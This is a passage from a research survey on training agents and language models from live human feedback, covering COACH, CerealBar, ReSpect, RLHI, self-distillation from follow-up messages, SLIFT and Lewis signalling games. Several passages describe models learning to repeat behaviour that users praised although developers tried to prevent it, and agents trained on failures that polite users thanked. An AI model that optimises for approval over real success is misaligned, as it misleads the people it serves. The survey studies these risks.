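COACH multiplies each piece of feedback, f, by the change that would make the latest action more likely:

Δθ = α f ∇ log π(a | s).

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, α is the size of the learning step, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of change that raises the probability of action a. Even faint praise strengthens an action, so a trainer can safely taper off. But someone who keeps pressing "good" out of politeness strengthens whatever the agent is doing, until it rarely tries anything else. If the person praises every action equally, the changes cancel out on average, because making one action more likely makes the others less likely. In a short session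 they may not cancel, and the agent can drift towards whatever it did first.

COACH therefore works best with trainers who give less praise as the agent learns. A robot trained with COACH learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, but the trainer was one of the researchers, who deliberately did this.

### Collecting cards with a partner

These systems taught an agent one task at a time. Suhr and Artzi (2022), in *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, applied live approval to language, where every new sentence is in effect a new task. They used CerealBar, a game in which two players move around a shared 3D world and collect cards. The players earn a point for each set of three cards that differ in colour, shape and number.

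One player, the leader, plans what the pair should do and types instructions for the other, the follower. The follower sees only part of the world, from its own position. It can move forward or backward, turn left or right, or stop to mark the instruction as finished. In this study a person always led and the agent always followed. The leader could press a button for approval or disapproval at any time while the agent moved. The leader could also "reboot" a hopeless attempt. This ended the attempt, cancelled any waiting instructions and counted as disapproval.

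The leaders were 108 Mechanical Turk workers whose pay rose with their score, so they had good reason to want a competent follower. To earn the higher rate for experts, they also had to give feedback on more than 75 percent of their instructions. People using a household robot would probably give feedback much less often.

The agent began by imitating people, from 8,790 instructions in 456 recorded games. Suhr and Artzi then repeated the following cycle:

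1. Workers play with the current agent, and the program records its actions, the leaders' presses and the time of each.
2. The program converts the presses into rewards for particular actions.
3. Suhr and Artzi train a new policy from scratch on the original human games and all the feedback so far.
4. The new agent replaces the old one.

The agent did not change during a round, whereas TAMER and COACH agents learn while the trainer watches. This gave Suhr and Artzi a stable agent to measure, but a leader's corrections had no effect on the game in progress. The policy also received only the current instruction. A leader and follower could not agree on a new use of a word halfway through a game, so the agent could learn only how this group of workers tended to use words.

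### Which action gets the credit

To allow for reaction time, Suhr and Artzi subtracted 0.2 seconds from the time of each press and gave the press to whichever action was under way at that earlier moment. In symbols,

rᵢ = sign of the sum of all fⱼ for which wᵢ < tⱼ − 0.2 ≤ wᵢ₊₁,

where rᵢ is the reward for action i, wᵢ is the time at which the action starts, and fⱼ is a press at time tⱼ, worth +1 or −1. If an action has no presses, or if its presses cancel out, it gets no reward at this stage.

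The program then gives each action without a reward the reward of the next action that has one, provided that action is among the next eight. Suppose the follower steps forward at 0.0 seconds, turns left at 0.9 and steps forward again at 1.8, and that its next action starts after 2.3. The leader presses approval at 1.0 and disapproval at 2.5.

| Action | Start | Press, after subtracting 0.2 seconds | Reward |
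|---|---|---|---|
| Step forward | 0.0 s | approval at 0.8 s | +1 |
| Turn left | 0.9 s | none | −1, passed back |
| Step forward again | 1.8 s | disapproval at 2.3 s | −1 |

Without the correction, the approval at 1.0 seconds would have gone to the left turn, which had only just begun. Passing the disapproval back makes sense if the leader waited to see where the turn was heading. But if the turn was fine and only the last step was wrong, the agent wrongly learns that the turn was bad. As an exception, Suhr and Artzi did not pass disapproval of a stop back to earlier actions, presumably because the follower may have done everything right and then stopped in the wrong place.

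The result depends on the assumed delay. If this leader had taken 0.8 seconds to react, the disapproval would apply to the left turn, at 1.7 seconds. TAMER would split the blame, and if every delay between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds is equally likely, it would assign five sixths to the last step and one sixth to the turn. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which extended COACH to larger networks, reports that a delay of just over one second worked for its trainers and task. No single delay suits every case, so a developer has to find one that fits the people giving feedback and the speed of the agent.

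Suhr and Artzi added some rules specific to the game. For example, when a leader approved of an action that produced an invalid set of cards, they dropped that action from the training data. Presses alone gave about 63 percent of actions a reward, and passing rewards back raised this to 82 percent. In a manual check of 100 instructions, about 7 percent of the rewards were wrong, and passing rewards back did not raise that rate. But it helped less than they had expected. In a later comparison, an agent that learned only from direct presses was about two points less accurate in the third round and soon caught up.

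### Why disapproval needs a brake

For each action a, the training step is

Δ = c · r · ∇ log π(a | x, o),

where x is the instruction, o is what the follower could see, and r is the reward. A reward of +1 makes the action more likely in that situation and a reward of −1 makes it less likely. The agent is not trained to seek later rewards, so like a TAMER agent it has no incentive to prolong a game to collect more praise.

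The factor c is there mainly because of the negative examples. The gradient of log π equals the gradient of π divided by π, so it can become enormous when π is tiny. Suppose the follower made a wrong turn that had a probability of 0.5, and training has since reduced that probability to 0.01. Dividing by 0.5 doubles the gradient of π, but dividing by 0.01 multiplies it by 100. The old disapproval would push hardest against a mistake the agent has almost stopped making, and these pushes could wreck the rest of the policy. Suhr and Artzi therefore set

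c = min(1, π now / π then),

where "π then" is the probability that the policy gave the action when the follower took it. In the example c is 0.01 / 0.5, or 0.02, and 0.02 times 100 is 2, the same multiplier as at the start.

The ratio can rise above 1 for a praised action. If the action's probability has grown from 0.5 to 0.9, the ratio is 1.8. The cap at 1 prevents the agent from giving extra weight to praise it has already learned from. Recorded human actions get r = 1 and c = 1.

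### How much did the players learn?

The main experiment ran for 11 rounds, with 3,368 games and 46,573 instructions, and cost about $16,000. The agent followed 66.7 percent of instructions correctly in the first round and 82.1 percent in the last, with most of the improvement in the first six rounds. The average score rose from 3.3 to 5.3 points. Leaders gave the training feedback live, but workers judged accuracy afterwards by watching replays of sampled instructions, so the agent could not have raised its accuracy just by pleasing the leader it was playing with.

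Leaders also approved of 60 percent of the agent's actions in the last round, up from 45 percent, and disapproved of about 5 percent, down from 10 percent. If their standards rose over the rounds, the agent's performance rose faster than those standards.

But the leaders had also been practising for 11 rounds, so some of the improvement could have come from them. User adaptation is when people change their behaviour as they get used to an agent. In CerealBar, instructions that named several cards were harder to follow, and they fell from 6.5 to 3.7 percent of the total. Instructions that mentioned a landmark such as a tree or a pond fell from 17.9 to 13.5 percent. Leaders may have learned which instructions the follower could handle and stopped giving the others.

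To separate the two effects, Suhr and Artzi ran the first agent again, alongside the last one. They assigned players to the agents at random and did not tell them which one they had. The first agent now got 70.4 percent of instructions right, up from 66.7, although it had not changed. The last agent got 83.6 percent. The players therefore accounted for 3.7 points of the total 16.9-point gain, or about a fifth.

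That fraction is fairly rough. The researchers estimated accuracy in this test from 400 instructions, so chance alone can easily shift a figure by two points. They also did not test the last agent with new players. If experienced players had picked up habits that suited the later agents in particular, those habits would have helped the first agent little, and the test would understate how much the players contributed. Still, the last agent beat the first by 13.2 points with the same pool of players, which user adaptation alone cannot explain.

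Studies without this kind of control are harder to trust, because people adapt even to machines that learn nothing. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviewed 20 papers on teaching robots. In some of the studies the robot's behaviour was fixed or scripted, but people still exaggerated their demonstrations and adjusted their timing because its gaze and movements made it look as if it was learning. It may not matter much which side adapts to reach a shared convention, but it does matter if the person has simply stopped asking for things the agent cannot do.

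### Throwing away the disapproval

In a second experiment, Suhr and Artzi ran several versions of the agent side by side for five rounds, with 200 games per version in each round. For one version they discarded all disapproval, including reboots, before training. Leaders could still press the button and did not know that it had no effect on training.

The agent that learned only from approval at first kept up with the one that learned from both kinds of feedback, but it fell behind from about the third round. In the fourth round it followed 76.8 percent of instructions correctly, against 81.0 percent for the other agent. It also received less approval and more disapproval, and leaders rebooted it more often. The four-point difference is modest, but disapproval was only a small part of the data. Each signal of disapproval may well be more useful than one of approval, because it marks a mistake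 the agent is still making, while approval mostly confirms what the agent already does.

The agent's starting point also matters. An agent that began with about a quarter of the human recordings improved from 34.8 to 64.2 percent over the five rounds. Live feedback can evidently improve a weak agent substantially, but people have to play with it while it is still weak, and players rated only 2 percent of its first-round games positively.

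### Feedback to robots since 2025

Ji and Chen (2025) returned to the problem of shifting standards in *Pref-GUIDE*, reanalysing ratings that 50 people had given live to agents in three simple computer games. They found that people rated nearly identical behaviour very differently at different times. They think people reward exploration early on and expect results later, though tiredness or inattention could produce the same pattern. They therefore compared only ratings from the same five seconds, when a person's standard had probably not changed, and trained a reward model on which behaviour the person rated higher. They then combined the reward models of all 50 people by voting. Agents that continued training on this pooled reward after the people had left did better in two of the games than agents trained on a detailed reward that experts had programmed. Pooling helps with careless raters,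 but it would also lose what one particular person means by "near".

Poole and Lee (2026), in *Feedback Manipulation Regularization*, object to comparisons of this kind because the agent learns to prefer one behaviour even when both are bad. They favour plain good-or-bad labels. In their navigation task, a person gave these labels while watching replays. Both positions have some merit. The virtual dog's trainers judged it against both its own past behaviour and the task, so a training method that uses only one of these standards loses part of what they meant.

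Much of the recent work with physical robots relies on people taking over the controls. A takeover signals disapproval and also shows what the robot should have done. In *Training in Deployment* (2026), a person takes over a working robot when necessary, training continues in the background, and the robot receives an updated policy between attempts, a much shorter cycle than CerealBar's rounds. *BEE* (2026) adds a model of how consistent people's corrections are. The robot stays close to the human in the aspects of a movement where corrections agree and has more freedom in the others. It averaged a 91.2 percent success rate over three real-world tasks, compared with 57.5 and 42.1 percent for two rival methods.

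Takeovers can be late too, and a fixed correction of 0.2 seconds will not solve this, because people often wait on purpose to see whether the robot recovers. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, point out that a driver who takes over just before a crash teaches the agent how to avoid a tree but not how to stay on the road. In their test with a simulated humanoid and equal amounts of help from a simulated expert, the standard method earned an average reward of 4,165 with prompt takeovers and 3,343 with late ones. In a simulated highway task, they asked live human experts to grade how late their takeovers had been on a four-point scale. With these grades, the share of runs that ended in a crash or off the road fell from 85 to 50 percent, and to 34 percent when they added runs without supervision.

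These methods require a person to watch the agent and press a button or steer at the right moment. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) argues that such explicit feedback is mentally demanding and disrupts the interaction, and instead uses signals that people give without trying to.

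## Inferring feedback from what users say and do next

Most people who talk to a language model never press a feedback button. They rephrase the request, correct the mistake, say thanks or move on. Someone who writes "I said size 9" is trying to get the right shoes rather than train the model, but the message still shows that the last answer was wrong. Such implicit feedback often includes what the person wanted instead, which a button press leaves out.

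Feedback of this kind is also common. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend read 300 conversations for *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) and found 101 cases in which a user reacted to the quality of an answer. They then extracted more than 170,000 cases automatically from a million conversations. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o sort the user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations between users and ChatGPT. In about 40 percent of the messages, the user moved on to a new request, and in 27 percent, the user refined the previous request or commented on the answer. Only 1.25 percent were praise. After the fifth turn, refinements and comments made up 83 percent of user messages. Messages that move on to a new request are the hardest to interpret, because the user may have got what they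 needed or given up.

People also react to answers without typing. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) used mouse tracking and webcams to record the mouse movements and gaze of 59 Mechanical Turk workers as they read answers from language models. Adding this data raised a reward model's accuracy at predicting people's preferences from 55 to 64 percent.

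### Spotting a complaint without understanding the task

Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) point out in *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* that a model can grade its own attempts at a task it is too weak to do, because the user has already judged them. The model only has to recognise that judgement in the user's response, and people express approval or disapproval in much the same few ways whatever the task is. Someone who overhears "no, not that one, go back" knows that something went wrong, even without knowing what the speakers are doing.

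Chen and colleagues built a training method called ReSpect on this idea and tested it with live partners in MultiRef, a reference game in which one player describes items for the other to pick out. Both players see the same ten tangrams, which are abstract shapes made of simple pieces, but in different orders. The speaker, always a person, knows which three to five of them are the targets and describes them in free text. The listener, always the model, can only select and deselect shapes. The pair wins if the listener selects exactly the targets within 20 turns.

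The shapes have no agreed names. One could be described as a bat, a lowercase "w" or a spaceship from *Star Wars*, so the listener has to work out what this speaker sees in it. Unlike the follower in CerealBar, the listener also receives the whole conversation so far, which it needs to interpret instructions like "the other one".

The model was IDEFICS2, which handles images and text and has 8 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues first trained it on 25 games between people. Mechanical Turk workers then played about 330 games per round with each version of the listener. After every round, a copy of the original IDEFICS2, with no training on the game, used the conversations to label the listener's moves.

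For each move, this copy received the text of the conversation, without the pictures, and had to say in one word whether the speaker's next message was positive or negative feedback. According to the prompt, corrections and words like "no" or "undo" usually mean the speaker is unhappy, while "good", "yes" or going on to the next stage means approval. The prompt also included an instruction to lean towards negative if a message sounded neutral. In another version, the model could also answer "neutral". The last move of a game got no label because no message followed it.

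Positive labels became a reward of 1, neutral ones 0 and negative ones −0.1, so a negative label counted only a tenth as much as a positive one. Chen and colleagues compared three ways of learning from the labels:

- Filtered fine-tuning copies the moves with positive labels and throws the others away.
- Policy gradient uses CerealBar's training step, with the same brake on negative examples but none on positive ones.
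- KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization) learns from single examples marked as desirable or undesirable. It leaves out the neutral ones.

Combining three rules with two kinds of labelling gave six versions. All six played the same set of games at the same time for three rounds, with random assignment. The best version, filtered fine-tuning with two labels, then played three more rounds.

That version won 31 percent of its games at the start and 82 percent in the sixth round, while pairs of people won every game. The average game shortened from 8.9 to 6.7 turns. Its individual moves improved less, matching what a human listener would have done 31 percent of the time at first and 53 percent at the end, so many of the wins must have involved mistakes that the pair then repaired.

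The speakers also changed, using fewer words and a smaller vocabulary in the early rounds, and less often writing "try again" or asking the listener to deselect everything. To measure how much this helped, Chen and colleagues brought back the first model during the last round, and it won 33 percent of its games. User adaptation therefore explains very little of the 51-point gain, unless the speakers picked up habits that suited only the later models.

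Other workers read a sample of the conversations afterwards and judged whether the speaker had been satisfied. Over 90 percent of the model's positive labels were correct, if a neutral reaction counts as correct. The model labelled only somewhat more than 60 percent of all moves correctly, but since its positive labels were mostly right, many of the errors must have been satisfied speakers it labelled as neutral or unhappy. Filtered fine-tuning tolerates such errors well because they only remove good examples from the training data. Labelling a bad move as good is worse, since the policy learns to repeat it.

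### Why disapproval helped in one game and not in the other

Learning only from positive examples worked best in MultiRef, whereas CerealBar's agent got worse when its developers discarded users' disapproval. Chen and colleagues explain their result by the number of possible actions. A CerealBar follower has five, so if it learns that turning left was wrong, four remain, and one of them is probably right. A MultiRef listener can leave any combination of ten shapes selected, which makes 1,024 possibilities. Lowering the probability of one wrong combination mostly raises the probability of other wrong ones.

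The comparison behind this is fairly clean. When the reward is 1, the policy-gradient step is the same as the step for copying the move, so filtered fine-tuning and policy gradient differ in little besides the negative examples. (KTO is harder to compare, because it continued from the previous round's model while the other two started afresh, and one KTO version began to produce commands that made no sense.)

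But the two games also differ in where the disapproval came from. CerealBar's leaders pressed a button, and few of the resulting rewards were wrong. MultiRef's negative labels came from a model instructed to lean towards negative, so it probably gave them to many moves that the speaker liked. Nobody has tested whether this difference matters by giving MultiRef's speakers a button or having people correct the negative labels before training.

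### Using what the person asked for instead

A complaint is more useful if the learner also gets a better alternative, and follow-up messages often describe one. Jin and colleagues used these descriptions in RLHI (Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction), which learns from stored WildChat conversations. When a user's message asks for an improvement, the model rewrites its earlier answer accordingly. The rewrite and the original then form a pair, with the rewrite preferred.

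Training uses direct preference optimisation, which applies the Bradley–Terry formula from the Playhouse project directly to the policy, without a separate reward model. The utility of an answer y is

U(y) = β log (π(y | x, p) / π₀(y | x, p)),

where x is the conversation, p is a short summary of the user's preferences drawn from their earlier conversations, π₀ is a frozen copy of the starting model, and β sets how sharply the model learns. Training raises σ(U(rewrite) − U(original)). A second variant works without a follow-up. The model writes 64 answers, a reward model scores them in light of the user's summary, and the best and worst form the pair.

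The conversations came from real users talking to a different model from the one trained on them. Jin and colleagues kept only the users' messages and had Llama 3.1 8B write new answers to put between them. In the training data, a user's complaint that ChatGPT was too brief might therefore follow a Llama answer that was long enough.

An OpenAI model then compared the trained model's answers with ChatGPT's original ones, judging as the user might. Llama won 32.5 percent of these comparisons before training and 52.0 percent afterwards. But a control version, which wrote its answers without seeing the old answer or the user's follow-up, reached 46.3 percent, so the follow-ups account for about 6 of the 19.5 points gained. Ten people also preferred the trained model to the original Llama 72.6 percent of the time, though they were judging on behalf of users they had never met.

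Most of the benefit depended on filtering the data. Jin and colleagues dropped rewrites that a reward model scored below the original, along with other low-quality examples. The trained model gained 23.4 points with this filter and only 2.5 without it. Because the filter applies a standard from outside the conversations, the final model reflects users' wishes only where they matched the reward model's scores.

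### A model that has seen the reply teaches one that has not

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use neither rewrites nor reward models. A language model can usually fix its answer after reading the user's complaint, so they run the same model twice over the answer it already gave, once with the original conversation and once with the follow-up added. They then train the model to respond to the original conversation more as it would if it had also seen the follow-up, a technique called self-distillation.

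The comparison works token by token, where a token is a word or part of a word. Write x for the conversation, o for the follow-up, and yᵢ for the i-th token of the answer. Each token gets the score

Aᵢ = log π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) − log π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens).

The score is positive if the model assigns the token a higher probability when the follow-up is in its context, and negative if it assigns a lower one. The score then replaces the reward in the usual policy-gradient step, Σ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens).

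In one of their examples, a user wants a plain YES or NO to the question of whether water is wet. The model answers "YES, water is wet." and the user replies that they had asked for YES or NO only. With made-up probabilities, the calculation could look like this:

| Token | Probability without the complaint | Probability with the complaint | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.70 | 0.77 | +0.10 |
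| , | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
| water | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.29 |
| is | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| wet | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.00 |

Almost all of the negative score is on the comma, where the model continued instead of stopping. After the comma, "water is wet" is a natural continuation with or without the complaint. "YES" has a slightly positive score. A thumbs-down would have counted against the whole answer, including the part that was right. The scores add up to −3.19, so the complaint made this answer about 24 times less likely.

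The teacher's prompt needs careful wording, because a model that only used a complaint to infer which answer had provoked it would make that answer more likely. Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore label the follow-up as a future message and instruct the model to let it guide the answer. They show that, under idealised assumptions about users and about how the model incorporates the message, the total score equals the user's hidden reward for the answer minus a normalising term.

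They trained on 14,000 real conversations that other researchers had selected from WildChat because they contained feedback. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the answers, so the data was off-policy. Qwen3-8B, an open model, rose from 49.3 to 51.9 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges the answers, and from 83.9 to 85.0 percent on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions. A smaller Qwen model gained 8 points on AlpacaEval but lost about 1 point on hard mathematics and coding questions. Training on a random sample of WildChat produced smaller gains, but performance did not collapse. One reason is that irrelevant messages have little effect on training. If a user asks for an email and then sends a multiplication problem, the scores used in training are close to zero.

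In tests with simulated users, a language model played someone who likes short, casual answers written for beginners. After 50 exchanges, a judge preferred the adapted model more than 85 percent of the time. When the simulated user's preferences reversed after 250 exchanges, the adapted model adjusted to the new ones.

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses both the evaluative and the directive information in a reply. A judge model rates several times whether the reply shows satisfaction, and the majority rating becomes a reward of +1, 0 or −1. The judge also checks whether the reply contains a usable correction, such as "You should have checked the file first." If it does, the judge condenses the correction into a hint, and the model is trained to predict without the hint what it predicts with it. The training loss is the sum of the terms from the two signals. The system learns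 while people use it, and the judging runs on a separate server so that nobody has to wait.

Language models played all the users in the personal-agent tests, which ran on OpenClaw, an agent that works on people's own devices. A student wanted homework that did not look machine-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. When all three shared one model that learned from both evaluative and directive signals, it took 10.3 sessions on average before its first answer suited them three times in a row. It took 14.1 sessions with the evaluative signal alone and 29.7 with the directive signal alone, probably because few replies contain a correction.

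The number of tokens the teacher scored also mattered. When it scored only the token the model had written, the combined method took 31.0 sessions instead of 10.3. Scoring the model's four most likely tokens at each position was enough to get the full benefit. This fits the explanation for MultiRef, since knowing that one token was wrong helps little if thousands of others are possible.

These tests provide little evidence about signals that nobody could program, though. The assistant was dissatisfied with any answer under 100 tokens, and the student objected to bold type and numbered lists. A programmer could have written both rewards in a few lines. When each user had a separate model, the method took 15.0 sessions, compared with 15.1 for two systems that simply store notes about the user.

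*UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) adapts a model to a user without changing its weights. It measures how the user's corrections change the model's internal activity, averages this change over several conversations, and adds the average to the model's activity when the same user asks something new. The method has so far been tested only on simulated users. With 40 of them, a judge model preferred the adjusted answers on topics that had not come up before.

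### How noisy real conversations are

The main evidence against learning from follow-ups comes from real users. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) hand-labelled every user message in 109 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS, a collection from a website where people compare models. They then used GPT-4o-mini to detect the same feedback. Even with an improved prompt, only 61 percent of the messages it flagged were feedback, and it found 36 percent of the messages that were. Newer models may well do better, but the task is also harder than in MultiRef, where nearly every message is about the listener's last move.

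Praise was a poor guide to the quality of an answer. In LMSYS, the requests that led to praise were of lower quality than average, and many came from users who praised the model for doing things its developers had tried to prevent. A system that treats praise as a sign of a good answer would learn to do those things more often.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the content of complaints helps. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to 20,000 WildChat requests whose original answers had left users unhappy, either with or without seeing the complaint, and trained small models on the results. The complaints helped on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short questions, where Vicuna scored 6.86 with them and 6.38 without. They hurt on WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests. Vicuna scored 23.4 with the complaints and 28.0 without, and Mistral scored 31.8 with them and 51.7 without.

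One suggested explanation is that the model learned to look for unspoken wishes, which helps when a request is vague but hurts when it is precise and the model should follow it closely. For example, someone who asks for a graph may think of labelling the y-axis only after seeing it. If training presents the labelled graph as the right answer to the first message, the model has to guess at things the user had not yet said.

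Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the feedback is good and the scoring is at fault. They planted errors in good answers, for example by swapping cause and effect, and asked models to improve the answers with or without feedback on the error. Qwen3-8B fixed 78 percent of the errors with feedback written by a model, and 43 percent without feedback. When the feedback came from real users' complaints, the figures were 53 and 26 percent. They then asked a stronger model to choose the better answer in cases where only the one written with feedback had solved the problem. For the larger of their two models, working with real complaints, this judge chose the corrected answer only 34 percent of the time.

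This weakens but does not overturn Liu and colleagues' result, which also relied on a language model as judge. Don-Yehiya and colleagues improved individual answers with the complaint in view and did not train a model on the improved answers, so the problem of guessing at unspoken wishes did not arise. With real complaints, their automatic check of whether an answer had solved the problem agreed only weakly with human annotators (kappa 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

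### Choosing which feedback to learn from

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that only about half of the complaints applied to everyone who might ask the same question. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the first recipe was not a mistake, and a model would be wrong to make every later recipe vegan.

*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) introduces SLIFT, a method based on this distinction. The model first splits the user's follow-up into separate points, then compares each with the original request. Let V be the set of answers that fully satisfy that request.

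- A point is a *Fix* if every answer in V must meet it. Correcting a false statement is a Fix.
- It is a *Spec* if only some of the answers in V meet it, such as a wish for an analogy from the kitchen.
- It is *Null* if it gives no reliable direction, for example because the user has asked for an unrelated poem.

In real conversations, Qwen3-8B classified 43 percent of the points it extracted as Spec, 38 percent as Null and only 19 percent as Fix, the one category suitable for changing how the model answers everyone.

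SLIFT uses the self-distillation method for Fixes, so that they become default behaviour. It uses Specs to train a second component, which either leaves each finished answer alone or suggests a refinement. This component changed fewer than a fifth of answers in every test. SLIFT does not learn from Nulls.

After training on real conversations, Ministral, a 14-billion-parameter model, gained almost 4 points on IFEval and 2.5 on AlpacaEval. When Li and colleagues treated Fixes and Specs the same way, it lost about 2 points on each benchmark. On MemoryBench, which uses simulated users, Qwen3-8B rose from 49.2 to 55.9 with SLIFT but only to 49.6 when it distilled whole follow-ups without sorting them.

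Li and colleagues also measured how much simulated users differ from real ones. They had a language model check whether each piece of feedback was relevant, identified a real problem, and was specific enough to act on. Simulated users gave fully usable feedback on 97.0 percent of tasks, and real users on 50.4 percent. Correcting for differences between the tasks narrowed the gap only slightly, to 96.7 against 54.0 percent. So the fast personalisation that Kleine Buening and colleagues and Wang and colleagues report is probably close to the best case. Real people would need more conversations to get the same effect, and some might never say what they want clearly enough.

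Researchers can also make simulated users more like real ones. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had a very small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, shop in a simulated online store by day and train each night on the attempts that seemed to have pleased its customers. The simulated customers were often vague, and some thanked the model warmly for a failed attempt before leaving. A separate model read their reactions and chose which attempts to train on.

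In three of five runs, this separate model mistook between one and three polite goodbyes for successes on the first night. The shopping model learned from these attempts, in which it had bought nothing, and mostly stopped buying. Its score dropped from about 13 out of 100 to between 0 and 3 and never recovered, while a model trained on the true outcomes reached 62. Across 97 two-week runs, those with a larger share of failures among their training examples tended to end with lower scores (a rank correlation of −0.81). Learning only from positive examples, which worked well in MultiRef, therefore depends on almost never mistaking a failure for a success.

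Kongsilp then had the separate model first check whether a reaction was a clear verdict, and ignore it if not. Four of five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks. By day 60 they had fallen to between 9 and 22, even though the examples they learned from were still mostly correct. Clear verdicts were rare, and the learning model seems to have kept changing without enough good examples to keep it stable. A larger model might be less fragile.

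Interpreting reactions more accurately cannot help when the users are mistaken. In a second test, the model handled customer service for simulated customers who saw only the conversation, not whether their booking or order had actually changed. The separate model interpreted their reactions correctly, but 80 percent of the attempts it passed on for training had failed, even though the customer had said thank you.

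## How an agent and a person come to share words

So far, feedback has mostly taught agents to use words as people already use them. It can also give meaning to a signal that had none. The simplest demonstration is a game from David Lewis's *Convention* that the philosopher Brian Skyrms later adapted for players who learn by trial and error. A coin toss puts the world in state 1 or state 2. The sender sees the state and sends signal A or signal B. The receiver sees only the signal and chooses act 1 or act 2. Both players win if the act matches the state. They cannot confer beforehand, and nothing about the signals suggests what they should mean.

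### Learning a code from wins alone

In *Learning to signal*, Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues worked out what happens if both players learn in about the simplest way possible. The sender has an urn for each state, and each urn starts with one ball marked A and one marked B. To choose a signal, the sender draws a ball from the urn for the current state and puts it back. The receiver has an urn for each signal, with balls marked 1 and 2, and chooses acts in the same way. After a win, each player adds a ball matching the one they drew to the urn it came from. After a loss, they leave the urns unchanged.

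Suppose that in the first round the state is 2, the sender draws A and the receiver draws 2. They win, so the sender's urn for state 2 now holds two As and one B, and the chance of sending A in that state has gone from 1/2 to 2/3. The receiver's chance of choosing act 2 after an A has also gone from 1/2 to 2/3. The next time the state is 2, they win with a probability of

2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 11/18, or about 0.61.

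The first product covers rounds when the sender sends A and the receiver takes it to mean state 2. The second covers rounds when the sender sends B, which the receiver has learned nothing about yet and can only guess at.

The win has lowered the chance of winning in state 1 to 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 5/12, or about 0.42, because the sender still sends A half the time there and the receiver now tends to take A to mean state 2. But this is also how B gets its meaning, since three in five wins in state 1 now come from B, so the next win there will probably strengthen B.

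| | Chance of winning in state 1 | Chance of winning in state 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After a win with A in state 2 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| After another win, with B in state 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Argiento and colleagues proved that, with probability 1, the players' share of wins approaches 100 percent. The players are equally likely to end up using A for state 1 and B for state 2, or the reverse. Both codes work equally well, as Lewis's definition of a convention requires, and early luck determines which one the players adopt.

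It isn't obvious that the players should get this far, because they could also get stuck babbling, with the sender choosing signals regardless of the state. The proof rules this out with the quantity

Q = x(1A) · x(2B) − x(1B) · x(2A),

where x(1A) is the share of all the sender's balls that are As in the urn for state 1, and so on. Q is zero when the sender is babbling. Once Q is above or below zero, learning pushes it further in the same direction on average. It starts at zero in the example, and the first win moves it to 1/25 − 2/25, or −0.04, which already favours the code in which A means state 2.

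With more than two states, this kind of learning can fail. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, proved that the expected payoff rises on average and converges, but the pair may settle on a flawed code. For example, with three states and three signals, the sender may use A for both state 1 and state 2, and either B or C for state 3. The receiver has to guess whenever A arrives, and the pair wins only two thirds of the time. Either B or C would be enough for state 3, but the sender gains nothing by trying C in state 2, because the receiver takes C to mean state 3. In simulations, about 9 percent of runs with three states failed to reach a perfect code, as did 21 percent with four states and 59 percent with eight.

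People develop a shared code much faster than simulated urn players do. Cochran and Barrett (2021), in *How signaling conventions are established*, had groups of twelve play live over computers, six as senders and six as receivers, with new random partners every round. The researchers chose symmetrical or mirror-image symbols so that none would suggest a meaning. After each round, the players learned whether they had won and what the state had been. In seven of eight sessions with two states and two signals, the group approached a shared code within 60 rounds, while simulated urn players in groups of the same size took a few thousand.

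The players seemed to keep a signal while it worked and switch only after it had failed several times in a row. *The efficacy of human learning in Lewis-Skyrms signaling games* (2021) proves that this rule leads to a perfect code with probability 1, however many states there are. (The one exception is the two-state game when both players switch after a single failure, because they can keep switching at the same time and missing each other.)

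How many failures a player tolerates also affects how easily the code changes. Someone who switches after one failure adapts quickly, but a single misread signal can break a working code. Urn players adapt too slowly, since a sender with a thousand As in an urn will keep sending A long after the receiver has started to read it differently.

### How people shorten their descriptions

People usually stretch existing words to cover something that has no name, rather than starting from meaningless signals. Psychologists have studied this since the 1960s with repeated reference games, in which one player, the director, repeatedly describes the same odd shapes to another, the matcher. Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer found in 1964 that the descriptions get much shorter as the shapes recur. A director might start with "the one that looks like an upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" and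 end up with "martini".

Herbert Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs's classic 1986 study had only eight pairs. Hawkins, Frank and Goodman (2019), in *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games*, analysed 83 pairs playing live in an online chat. Each pair went through twelve tangrams six times. After every turn, the director saw which shape the matcher had picked, and the matcher saw which one was right.

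Different pairs settled on different names, and each pair's names became more stable as the game went on. Directors dropped whole phrases at a time, not random words, and kept mainly nouns and adjectives. They were most likely to keep the words that had best distinguished a shape from the others at the start, so the choice of name was not entirely arbitrary.

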